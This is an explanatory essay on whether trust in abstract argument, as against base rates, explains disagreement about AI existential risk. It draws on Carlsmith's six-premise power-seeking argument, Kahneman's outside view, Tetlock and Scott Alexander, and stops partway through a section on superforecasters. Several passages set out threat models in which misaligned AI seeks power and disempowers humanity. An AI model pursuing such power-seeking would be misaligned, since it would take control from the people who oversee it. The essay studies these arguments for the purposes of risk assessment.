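# Does trust in abstract argument over base rates predict belief in AI risk?

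## What is the proposed divide, and what would count as evidence for it?

People who have studied advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree sharply about whether it will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that prominent researchers' estimates of the probability range from Yann LeCun's effectively zero to Roman Yampolskiy's 99%. One proposed explanation is that the two sides differ in how much they trust abstract argument, whatever the subject.

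Suppose two people read the same argument for an AI catastrophe, look for a flaw, and don't find one. The first becomes worried because the premises look right to her and the conclusion seems to follow. The second doesn't, because he has met convincing arguments about the future before and most of what they predicted didn't happen. He will wait for something he can observe. Admirers of the first reader's habit call it "taking ideas seriously", which means changing one's beliefs and conduct when an argument seems sound, however unusual its conclusion. The blogger Scott Alexander calls the second reader's habit "epistemic learned helplessness".

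Her reasoning is argument-driven, meaning she bases her forecast mainly on an explicit chain of premises about how AI works. He relies on a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in past cases he judges similar.

### The basic AI risk argument

The argument runs roughly as follows. Companies have strong reasons to build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and some of these systems may become far more capable than people. Developers do not know how to give a system exactly the goals they intend, so some systems will be misaligned, meaning they have goals or behave in ways that people did not intend and would not want. More resources and the ability to keep running help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same kinds of power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this tendency instrumental convergence. If people could not stop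 a misaligned system that sought power, it might take control from humanity for good.

Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, gives the gist in a sentence of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022): AI agents of this kind would hold great power, and if something were wrong with their goals, taking power away from people could by default serve those goals. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out Carlsmith's full version as six premises about the period up to 2070:

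- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
- The problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered.
- That outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

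Other versions have different starting points. The literature review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) contrasts Carlsmith's reasoning from first principles with Ajeya Cotra's claim that the most straightforward way of training advanced AI will probably lead to a loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures.

Thorstad rejects the argument. He grants that power would help an agent reach many goals, but denies it follows that most intelligent agents would pursue power, let alone to the point of disempowering everyone. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he points out, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Whether or not he is right, he is disputing a premise, so he is a poor match for the unmoved reader above. Counting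 everyone with a low estimate of AI risk as someone who distrusts arguments would therefore assume the link that the evidence is supposed to test.

### Inside views, outside views and forecasting records

Psychologists drew a version of this contrast before the debate about AI risk began. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Someone who takes the inside view predicts from the details of the case at hand, while someone who takes the outside view predicts from the record of similar cases.

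The standard example is a story Kahneman tells in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated this team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost interest, and no school used the textbook.

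The other curriculum teams were the reference class, the set of past cases from which Fox took his base rate. Fox had known about those teams all along, but he still wrote down an optimistic estimate, as everyone else did. The inside view came so naturally that he did not connect what he knew about them with his own estimate.

Kahneman admits that the story is weak evidence, calling the accuracy of Fox's figures in this instance "surely a fluke." He argues for the outside view on general grounds, provided that the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. Kahneman and Lovallo went further and thought it obvious that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate when people apply both methods with equal skill. The economist Robin Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, quoted that judgment from a review by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara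 Mellers and applied it to technology. He suggested that people may overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that would produce an innovation when they could look up how long similar innovations took. The unmoved reader thinks something similar about AI.

People have since come to use "inside view" and "outside view" more loosely. Tetlock and Mellers counted extrapolating a trend as part of the inside view, for instance, while many people now call any appeal to past data an outside view. *Inside outside view*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, mentions one proposal to replace "outside view" with more precise terms. A study of reasoning style would have to decide in advance how to classify cases like trend extrapolation, since a forecaster who extends a graph of AI progress could fit either category.

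Tetlock's own research supplied much of the evidence that people cite against confident theorists. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from political experts and checked them against events. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. According to Jason Collins's notes on the book, they barely beat a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes the same probability. They did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Cognitive style separated the accurate experts from the inaccurate ones, while experience and forecasting in one's own field did not. Using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called experts who build their predictions on a single coherent theory hedgehogs, and those who know many things and have a more flexible and tentative style foxes. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports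 that foxes forecast significantly better.

The worried reader corresponds only loosely to the hedgehog, and the unmoved reader to the fox. Someone who weighs a dozen independent arguments about AI and holds each of them tentatively is relying on argument but thinking like a fox. A person can also reason from base rates like a hedgehog, by applying one rule, such as "the world changes slowly", to every question.

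Most of the skeptical forecasts in studies of AI risk come from superforecasters, a group that emerged from Tetlock's later work. His Good Judgment Project competed in government-funded forecasting tournaments. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that ordinary people in those tournaments forecast as accurately as experts in some domains, and perhaps more accurately. Superforecasters are generalists whom organizers selected for very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. They need not distrust arguments to qualify, and the forecasts that qualified them included no questions about the year 2100.

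### Four claims that need different evidence

People who attribute the disagreement over AI to reasoning style may have any of four claims in mind:

1. The concerned and the skeptical reason differently about AI.
2. They reason differently about other subjects too.
3. Among people with the same knowledge, trust in argument predicts belief in AI risk.
4. Trust in argument causes belief in AI risk.

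A researcher could test whether the camps reason differently about AI by collecting the reasons people give for their forecasts and having coders who do not know the forecasts sort those reasons into premises about how AI works and appeals to past cases. A clear difference between the camps would support the claim. The claim would fail if both camps relied on premises to the same degree and disagreed only about which ones were true. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a difference of this kind in its 2023 study of two opposed camps. *Why They Disagree* (2025) appears to be evidence against the claim. It catalogued the causal mechanisms that speakers relied on in debates over existential risk from AI, and found 38 on one side and 32 on the other. But the study deliberately focused on causal reasoning, and anyone in a debate has to produce arguments, whatever persuaded them originally.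 A count of mechanisms also does not show how much weight each speaker put on them.

Even if the difference over AI is real, it could come from the subject rather than the people. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its study suggested that those who predict a break with the past need theory to explain why the future will differ, while those who expect no break can point to the record. On this account, the two camps might swap methods if the topic changed. Another commenter thought it was premature to call this a difference in worldview before checking whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on most questions or only on this one, where the trust might be special pleading for a favored idea. The institute listed the question as open.

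The check would be to give the same people questions unrelated to AI on which a detailed argument and a base rate disagree. If the people who worry about AI sided with the argument more often than everyone else on these questions too, the difference would look general. The questions need to be chosen carefully, because a taste for dramatic conclusions could be mistaken for trust in argument. Kahneman's curriculum is a useful model because the detailed plan was reassuring and the base rate was alarming. Someone who prefers arguments should side with the plan in a case like that.

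Even if people differ in their general style of reasoning, that might not explain who fears AI, because their knowledge differs too. Field emailed 1,090 people in machine learning and AI safety, and 111 answered. Of these, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. So some skeptics may never have heard the argument, let alone rejected it. The most concerned knew slightly less about the practical side of machine learning. Testing whether trust in argument predicts belief therefore requires comparing people who know about equally much about AI safety and practical machine learning, with their style measured on questions unrelated to AI. The claim would gain support if the correlation survived this comparison and lose support if it vanished. The comparison would not be fully conclusive, though. If someone reads about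 AI safety because she enjoys following arguments, holding her reading constant removes part of the effect that the researcher is looking for.

Causation is the hardest of the four to establish. The belief may shape the reasoning style, because a person who came to fear AI through a long argument may then trust long arguments more. People may also pick up both the belief and the style from friends and colleagues. Researchers could separate these possibilities by measuring people's reasoning style before they encounter the AI risk argument and following them afterward. A better test would randomly assign some people to training in the use of reference classes, then ask everyone about AI. If the training changed people's forecasts about other things but not their forecasts about AI, that would be strong evidence against a causal role for reasoning style.

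Field's survey randomly assigned each participant to read one of four passages, among them a summary of alignment fears by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a WIRED article that mentioned no existential risk. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. This design can show whether a passage changes minds, but it varies which argument people read, not how much weight they give to arguments. A survey that also measured reasoning style beforehand could at least show whether people who trust arguments change their views more after reading one.

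### Most forecasters use both

The worried reader and the unmoved reader are extremes, and few people match either. Kahneman describes the base rate as an anchor for further adjustment. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess of her height is the city's average for women. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high-school basketball team, you raise the guess. Engineers rely on very detailed models of bridges that do not yet exist, and the bridges mostly stand. A character in *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue on LessWrong, replies that people trust engineers' calculations because they have a record of success, so the outside view itself justifies using the inside view. That seems right about bridges, but no comparable record of tested predictions exists for AI catastrophe, so the choice between the two extremes matters much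 more there. Any sensible measure of reasoning style would have to capture how far a good argument moves someone from the base rate.

Trust in argument can also reduce worry. The optimists in *Why They Disagree* had causal arguments too, for example that AI is designed rather than evolved, and so lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people. Someone who accepts that argument and its full implications could give a lower estimate of the risk than a cautious believer in base rates would. By itself, then, trust in argument should predict both very high and very low estimates. It would predict worry only among people who found the arguments for catastrophe the most persuasive of those they had met.

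## When is it reasonable to distrust a convincing argument?

Scott Alexander named the habit of remaining unmoved by convincing arguments in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), a post on his old LiveJournal blog. A friend in business had complained that he couldn't find people with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that if someone shows you a valid argument, you should accept its conclusion, even if it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that spreading this skill would be a terrible idea.

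His evidence was his own experience of reading pseudohistory when he was young. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, for example, seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so dumb. He read the rebuttals to the rebuttals and was convinced again, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

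He stopped trusting Velikovsky's arguments after reading other pseudohistorians. Some argued almost as well as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. For instance, one traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, while another traced it to a shift in the Earth's orbit. At least some of the arguments that had convinced him were therefore wrong, and he concluded that finding an argument about ancient history convincing was very little evidence that it was true. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe. If someone gives him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age worked completely differently, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

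Alexander then made a more general argument. He could out-argue the average uneducated person on most topics, and experts could do the same to him. He thinks someone whom every politician and crooked businessman can out-argue does well to reject anything that sounds weird. In the version he reposted in 2019, he calls taking ideas seriously the wrong strategy "for 99% of people, 99% of the time", or at least the last skill a person should learn. He gives no data for those percentages, and he still trusts his own reason in most cases other than infamously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

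Some early readers had been more successful at judging strange claims. Chris Hallquist had followed the dispute between evolutionists and creationists through replies and counter-replies until it became clear who was right. Alexander answered that this was an unusually easy case, because evolution was so probable to begin with and experts had rebutted creationists point by point, which historians rarely do for pseudohistorians. Another reader, celandine13, had once been confused about "strong AI". She read papers and textbooks, talked to friends who were AI researchers, and became surer that the ideas she had doubted were false. A third reader replied that he knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as self-aware and confident, and who thought global warming was a hoax.

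### The ideal of taking ideas seriously

Some people on LessWrong admired the habit that Alexander was warning against. Will Newsome described it fully in *Taking Ideas Seriously* (2010), which treats a person's beliefs as a connected web. Taking an idea seriously means changing one belief and then revising every other belief the change affects. Most people compartmentalize instead, like a scientist who never applies laboratory standards to religion.

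Newsome held up Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has long warned of a catastrophe from AI, as a model. When Yudkowsky first read about the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms the world, he saw at once that the idea had implications for everything else he believed, rather than finding it interesting and moving on to study string theory. Newsome's list of ideas that deserved more attention began with existential risks and also included the Singularity.

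People who learned to take ideas seriously from posts like Newsome's therefore encountered the belief in AI risk at the same time, as an example of taking an idea seriously. A correlation between this style of reasoning and the belief among LessWrong readers could simply reflect what they learned on the forum.

Newsome's ideal was for people to reason explicitly about why an idea might be wrong as well as right, rather than believe whatever they read last. He has since withdrawn his endorsement of the post, and LessWrong's reference page on the term warns that the habit can leave people open to convincing but wrong arguments if they lack the skill to evaluate them.

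In *Rationalists Are Less Credulous But Better At Taking Ideas Seriously* (2014), Alexander tried to separate credulity from seriousness using survey data. He compared newcomers to the LessWrong community with experienced members on cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Newcomers gave it a 21% chance of working on average and experienced members 15%, yet 13% of the experienced members had signed up and none of the newcomers had. Alexander took this to mean that experienced members were more likely to act on the idea despite believing in it less. But a commenter's breakdown showed that people who wanted to sign up but hadn't yet done so put the chance at 32% on average, against about 7% for people still considering it. A low group average can therefore hide a minority who are both confident and active, so we can't tell from the survey whether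 training made anyone better at acting on an idea they thought unlikely.

One of Newsome's commenters defended compartments by comparing the mind to a warship, whose builders divide the hull so that one hole doesn't sink it. He argued that everyone ends up with some mistaken ideas and that compartments limit the damage. He thought the Singularity was one of those mistakes. Someone else pointed out that the design works badly if small holes are common and the crew never repairs a leak that stays in one compartment.

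Phil Goetz had made a similar case for compartments a year earlier, in *Reason as memetic immune disorder*. He began with religious converts, who sometimes try to follow commandments that people raised in the religion have learned to ignore. Goetz thought that cultures develop something like antibodies to their dangerous ideas. These antibodies are often illogical, so a person who learns to demand consistency may lose them and keep the dangerous idea. *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* (2017) describes the mechanism more formally: if you already believe P, and reasoning convinces you that P implies Q, you have to accept Q even if P was a bad idea.

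Goetz's evidence is thin. He cites a 2005 analysis of 75 Muslim terrorists, of whom more than half had attended a Western college and only 9% a madrassa, and suggests that Western ideas about logical consistency had removed their immunity. But people who study abroad also differ from their neighbors in money, isolation and ease of travel. One commenter noted that conversion takes zeal, so converts were probably zealous already. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and another commenter connected it to AI. He wrote that almost everyone says saving the world would be good and all lives matter equally, but the founders of the Singularity Institute, an early organization concerned with AI risk, acted on these beliefs and people found them weird. He meant this as praise, but on Goetz's account the founders' behavior could equally be a symptom of lost immunity.

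### How much a convincing case should count

Alexander said in passing that ignoring such arguments is the correct Bayesian action. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a thesis is true once you have met a convincing case for it:

P(true | convincing) = P(convincing | true) × P(true) ÷ P(convincing)

The last term covers every convincing case you might meet, whether the thesis behind it is true or false.

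Suppose that 1 in 100 unusual theses is true, and that you are convinced by the arguments for 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Out of 10,000 such theses, 100 are true and 9,900 are false, so you accept 90 true ones and 2,970 false ones. Only about 3% of the theses you accept are true. A better judge, who also accepts 90 of the true theses but is convinced by only 2% of the false ones, accepts 198 false theses, so about 31% of the theses she accepts are true.

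Alexander describes the extreme case, in which false theses convince you as often as true ones. A convincing argument should then leave your starting probability unchanged. The table adds a second starting probability, with 1 in 10 unusual theses being true.

| Share of false theses that convince the reader | Probability after a convincing case, if 1 in 100 is true | Probability after a convincing case, if 1 in 10 is true |
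|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10% |
| 30% | 3% | 25% |
| 2% | 31% | 83% |

Two people can therefore find the same argument equally convincing and follow the same rule, yet reach very different conclusions. A difference in how well they tell good arguments from bad, or in how often they think theses of this kind turn out to be true, is enough. Neither has to be irrational or distrust arguments in general.

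But readers don't know their own error rate. If a reader thinks she is equally likely to be a poor judge or a good one, her estimate should be about 5%, well below the midpoint of about 17% between the poor judge's 3% and the good judge's 31%. Poor judges are convinced much more often than good ones, so being convinced is itself a reason to suspect that she is a poor judge. I think this is the best argument for Alexander's caution, and it doesn't require her to start out believing she is a poor judge.

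His pseudohistories suggest a way for readers to find out. If five mutually exclusive theories all convince a reader, at least four of them are wrong. She could run the same check on AI by reading the best cases that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity and that it almost certainly won't, and noting whether each convinces her while she is reading it. If both do, she has learned that a mistaken argument on this subject can convince her, and she should change her views less in response to either.

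The error rate also varies by subject. A historian may immediately spot a bad argument about the Bronze Age but fall for one about nutrition. It depends on the arguer too, since a case that clever people have polished for years will convince more readers whether or not it is true. If that is right, a person's trust in argument should vary with the subject and the arguer, and a single score would miss much of that variation.

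### What the policy costs

A reader who ignores every convincing case for an unusual thesis will miss all the true ones. Alexander admits this, and is glad that some people never develop epistemic learned helplessness, because only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. A commenter called komponisto said he would accept more homeopaths and terrorists in exchange for a more rational population. Alexander doubted that the trade would be worthwhile because he expected many new terrorists and homeopaths for each person who became more rational, though neither had figures to support his view.

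In the example, the poor judge moves from 1% to 3% and remains far from convinced. But even a 3% chance of a catastrophe may justify considerable effort to prevent it. So distrust of argument can more easily explain why someone thinks a catastrophe is unlikely than why they are indifferent to the risk.

Another worry is that deferring to others on some subjects will turn into deferring on all of them. Alexander defers to archaeologists about archaeology, where he knows he is gullible. Someone who defers whenever other people disagree has adopted what Yudkowsky calls modest epistemology, which he criticizes in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. *Book review: Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), on the blog Bayesian Investor, loosely summarizes modesty as reluctance to believe you know better than the average person.

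Yudkowsky argues that it would be absurd to judge your own reliability only by the average reliability of everyone who makes the same general claim. Dreamers usually think they are awake, so people often think they are awake when they are dreaming. By this rule, he says, you should give yourself about a one in three chance of being asleep now. An atheist should also move most of the way toward belief in God, because most people believe. When Yudkowsky put this to a defender of modesty, the answer was "just no". Yudkowsky replied that a modest person who may say "just no" about God is already deciding when to trust his own reasoning.

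In the example, the modest rule requires every reader to use the average reader's error rate, even one with good evidence that hers is lower. That seems to be a mistake, but it is less clear how many people make it. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* agrees with Yudkowsky that people should decide case by case when to trust experts, but its author finds this fairly obvious and hadn't come across the extreme modesty Yudkowsky describes.

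A milder version avoids the objection. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the credence you have by your own lights from the one you have all things considered. You might think a thesis 80% likely on the arguments, but 60% likely after allowing for the people you respect who disagree. This distinction also addresses a worry among people who work on AI alignment that a researcher who keeps doubting each assumption will never follow an idea far enough to learn whether it is any good. She can explore the idea using her own-lights credence and bet using the all-things-considered one. If she had to give one number in a survey that didn't specify which credence to report, her answer could resemble that of either reader in the original example.

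A crackpot also thinks he has good evidence that his judgment is better than average. Yudkowsky answers that people can misuse any advice about reasoning, just as programmers can write bad code in any language. I think he is right that this is no reason to discard good advice, but his answer doesn't help readers work out whether they are crackpots. He also warns in *Living in an Inadequate World* that sloppy thinkers will always find a way to dismiss the physicists as part of a broken academic system, whether or not the system is broken.

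### The demand for experience

Some critics of the AI risk argument object to the kind of argument it is, drawing on the 18th-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that people learn what causes what only from experience. Reasoning alone can establish the angles of a triangle, but the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would cause a catastrophe is about cause and effect, and nobody has experience of such machines to support it. Hume also warned against drawing out too long a chain of consequences, because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning. The critics find a further reason for doubt in his history of England, where so many events depended on circumstances that nobody at the time could have foreseen.

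Humeans of this kind want wider uncertainty and more research on existing systems, but they don't conclude that AI is safe. The AI company Anthropic has similarly said that it finds even near-term systems very hard to predict, and that some serious problems may appear only in very advanced ones. It has therefore spread its research across easier and harder scenarios.

Wider uncertainty favors the skeptics less than it might appear to. The claim that a superintelligent machine would leave people unharmed is also about cause and effect, and we have no experience of such machines to support it either. Wider uncertainty also makes very low estimates of the risk hard to defend. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that later evidence will justify putting the risk at 5% or more, her estimate today can't consistently be below 0.5%, which is 10% of 5%. A Humean who is unsure what the evidence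 will show should therefore find it hard to be as confident as Yann LeCun that the risk is low.

Waiting for experience is sensible when mistakes are survivable, but nobody can learn from human extinction. Yudkowsky argues that once AI passes a certain level of capability, researchers who can't foresee a danger before running an experiment will die in it. He therefore wants them to practice now by predicting each experiment's result in writing before they see it. This proposal is fairly Humean, since it tests theories against experience while the tests are still safe. The remaining disagreement is about whether milder failures will come first and give enough warning, and people can disagree about that even if they trust abstract argument equally.

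Experience doesn't settle everything either. When a reader told Alexander simply to test his mental models against reality, he answered that this was the problem, because studies conflict and people have to decide which ones to believe. Crackpots do the least damage on questions that are easy to test, like those in simple physics.

### Which arguments deserve an exemption?

Nobody in this debate ignores every argument, so a workable policy of distrust needs a rule for exceptions. Alexander's rule is roughly to trust your own reason unless the subject is notorious for deception and you know little about it. Paul Graham, a programmer and startup investor, considers who is proposing the idea. In *Crazy New Ideas* (Graham, 2021), he grants that most implausible ideas are bad, but says he would be very reluctant to dismiss one from a reasonable person who is an expert in the field. Such a person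 knows how implausible the idea sounds, so proposing it anyway suggests that she knows something others don't.

Both rules are harder to apply to AI than to the Bronze Age. Alexander could defer to archaeologists because they broadly agreed, but prominent AI researchers disagree about AI risk, so deferring to experts requires choosing which ones. It's also unclear who counts as an expert, because the argument for AI risk combines claims about machine learning with claims about goals, power and human institutions. Graham's rule is a reason not to laugh at the argument, since some reasonable specialists accept it. But the rule doesn't give a probability that the argument is right, and it applies equally to a surprising argument that AI is safe.

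Alexander's own view of AI suggests that his distrust is selective. A 2021 copy of the wiki article *Scott Alexander* reports that he considers immediate disaster unlikely but thinks the threat from superintelligent AI is worth taking seriously and that now is a good time to research it. It also calls him a persistent critic of ideologies that expect a catastrophe to sweep away the present order and bring in a golden age. This account is secondhand, but it fits his 2013 post, where he made an exception for himself and didn't claim to be helpless before every argument. In that post he listed arguments that he had never heard anyone refute coherently and that nobody he knew fully lived by, such as Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, but he didn't include the argument for AI risk. A questionnaire on whether convincing arguments usually deserve belief would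 probably have grouped him with the unmoved reader and wrongly predicted his view of AI.

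## How much confidence survives an argument with many steps?

A person can find every step of an argument likely and still think the conclusion unlikely. If each of six steps has a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is about 12%. So an unconvinced reader can justify a low estimate without pointing to a history of failed arguments.

Carlsmith carried out this multiplication in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true, which is what the upright bar means here:

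P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

He defined powerful AI agents as systems that make plans, understand what power over people would gain them, and beat the best humans at tasks such as science or persuasion. In April 2021 he put the first premise, that such systems would be feasible by 2070, at 65%. He then gave 80% for incentives, 40% for the difficulty of alignment, 65% for harmful power-seeking (more than a trillion dollars of damage), 40% for full disempowerment and 95% for that being an existential catastrophe. The product of all six is about 5%.

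He had reasons for the two low figures. He expected that it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways, but that it might not be so hard to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually encounters. He also pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less harm than humans losing control.

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10%, in a note from May 2022. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, but modest changes to them would be enough to produce the increase. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points brings the product to about 12%, and lowering each by ten brings it below 2%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood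 and what he had been thinking about.

Two people who are 20 points apart on each of five premises therefore end up more than sixfold apart on the conclusion. Some of the gap between concerned and skeptical people could come from moderate disagreements about AI that happen to point the same way, even if everyone reasons the same way. Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's argument gave overall probabilities from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). They had all been asked to assess the same explicit chain of premises, so working through an argument doesn't push everyone toward the same answer.

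### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks estimates like Carlsmith's are too low. His standard example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee and gave him a 2% chance, but Trump won the nomination.

Yudkowsky, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), says the main mistake is failing to use conditional probabilities. He suspects that Silver judged Trump's later contests by what he believed in 2015, when he should have asked what he would believe after watching Trump win the earlier ones.

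An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate faces six hurdles and is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of clearing each one, or weak, with a 10% chance. His chance of clearing all six is about 27%. Before the race, his chance at each hurdle is 50%, and multiplying those six chances together gives only 1.6%. That figure is too low because a candidate who clears the first hurdle is probably strong, so his chance at the second is 82%, and it keeps rising with each hurdle he clears.

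The AI argument would work the same way if some hidden fact made several premises true together. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith suggested a few candidates, including very rapid AI progress and civilization's general incompetence at handling danger. But he doubted that all the premises are correlated. For instance, the difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with when advanced AI arrives.

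People may also avoid probabilities that sound overconfident, even when the evidence supports them. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a wiki entry, gives the example of betting markets in late March 2016, which put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at about 75%. That corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention once he had them. Without a market price as support, a careful forecaster might have hesitated to give the 90% figure.

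In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will drift toward 50% for each, and so toward a total of 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps. That is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method. When he tried the method himself, his off-the-cuff figures multiplied to 77% with a three-premise version of the argument and 69% with all six premises, although his opinion of AI hadn't changed in between.

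Carlsmith had anticipated that the number of premises might affect the result, and the appendix to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* includes a three-premise version of the argument. Its probabilities are 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%, as in the six-premise version. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he deliberately kept his answers consistent across versions and was used to thinking in six premises.

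The multiplication also leaves out every route to catastrophe that skips one of the premises. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith therefore called the result a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two. Soares thought the estimate omitted more than that. Carlsmith replied that nearly every story of an AI takeover includes advanced AI, enormous damage and a loss of control, so he didn't expect the neglected routes to account for most of the probability.

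The equation is still a theorem of probability, and it gives the right answer with the right inputs. The dispute is about whether people can supply those inputs, and the Trump forecast doesn't settle that. It is a single case, and events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky also chose it after it had failed, and he admits it was too late to register his disagreement in advance.

Carlsmith also argued that some predictions do require many separate things to happen. His example was a forecast that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you on New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery. Treating such a forecast as a single step would hide how unlikely it is. People can also make an outcome look too likely by listing many routes to it and slightly overrating each. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give the outcome about a 40% chance.

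Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI, ends *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* by saying that he has never estimated a probability by multiplying along a chain of steps and doesn't recommend it. This complicates the idea that people fear AI because they trust long chains of argument. He might well agree with a questionnaire item such as "I distrust conclusions that depend on many uncertain steps" if he took it to be about forecasts like Silver's. A skeptic might well agree with it too, with the argument for AI risk in mind.

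### Which outcome needs everything to go right?

The same arithmetic can make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity will survive advanced AI only if researchers learn how to align it, the leading companies use what the researchers learn, and governments stop careless developers from deploying anything dangerous. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is only about 34%. Someone who thinks she is being fairly optimistic about every safeguard would then put the chance of catastrophe at about 66%.

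Soares listed three requirements for survival: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He said these weren't his own numbers. He wanted to show that Carlsmith had listed the requirements for catastrophe but not for survival, and that this choice might have produced the result.

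Carlsmith had tried rewording his premises to describe things going well. That version gives about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares was unimpressed, because any one of the good outcomes listed was still enough for survival.

Someone who accepts Carlsmith's premises and puts each of the three safeguards at 70% gets a 5% chance of catastrophe from the premises and a 34% chance of survival from the safeguards. The remaining 61% belongs to futures in which at least one premise is false and at least one safeguard is absent. For example, governments might do nothing, but ordinary training might still produce well-behaved systems. All these futures count as survival if she treats Carlsmith's list as complete, and as catastrophe if she treats the safeguards as strictly necessary.

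Carlsmith made essentially this point in reply to Soares. He thought that the answer would depend mainly on how likely it is that humanity needs all three requirements, which he was sure was less than 100%. The full formula for the safeguards shows how much that matters:

P(survival) = P(all safeguards) + P(survival | a safeguard is missing) × P(a safeguard is missing)

If survival is impossible without every safeguard, the total chance of survival is 34%. If people would survive half the time anyway, it is 67%, and if they would survive nine times out of ten, it is 93%. Her confidence in the safeguards is the same in all three cases, but her view of the default, meaning what happens when nobody manages anything special, changes. She can't work out the default by multiplication, so she has to judge it from what she knows about AI and how people respond to danger.

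On the second of these, Soares and Carlsmith both drew on history. Soares called the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. He doubted that governments unable to stop a handful of academics would stop large companies that profit from AI. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, where much smaller disasters provoked strong reactions. He also expected people to have years of experience finding and correcting failures in weaker systems. Soares thought there would probably be no comparable warning from AI, because few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone.

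Two people who had set out an unusually explicit argument about AI compared past disasters when they reached one of its most important steps. They would be hard to classify as relying on either premises or precedents.

### What superforecasters thought of the premises

The forecasting company Good Judgment, which grew out of Tetlock's project, asked a group of superforecasters to assess Carlsmith's argument. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, funded the exercise. The superforecasters first gave probabilities and wrote reviews in isolation. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the reviewers could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters added forecasts. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

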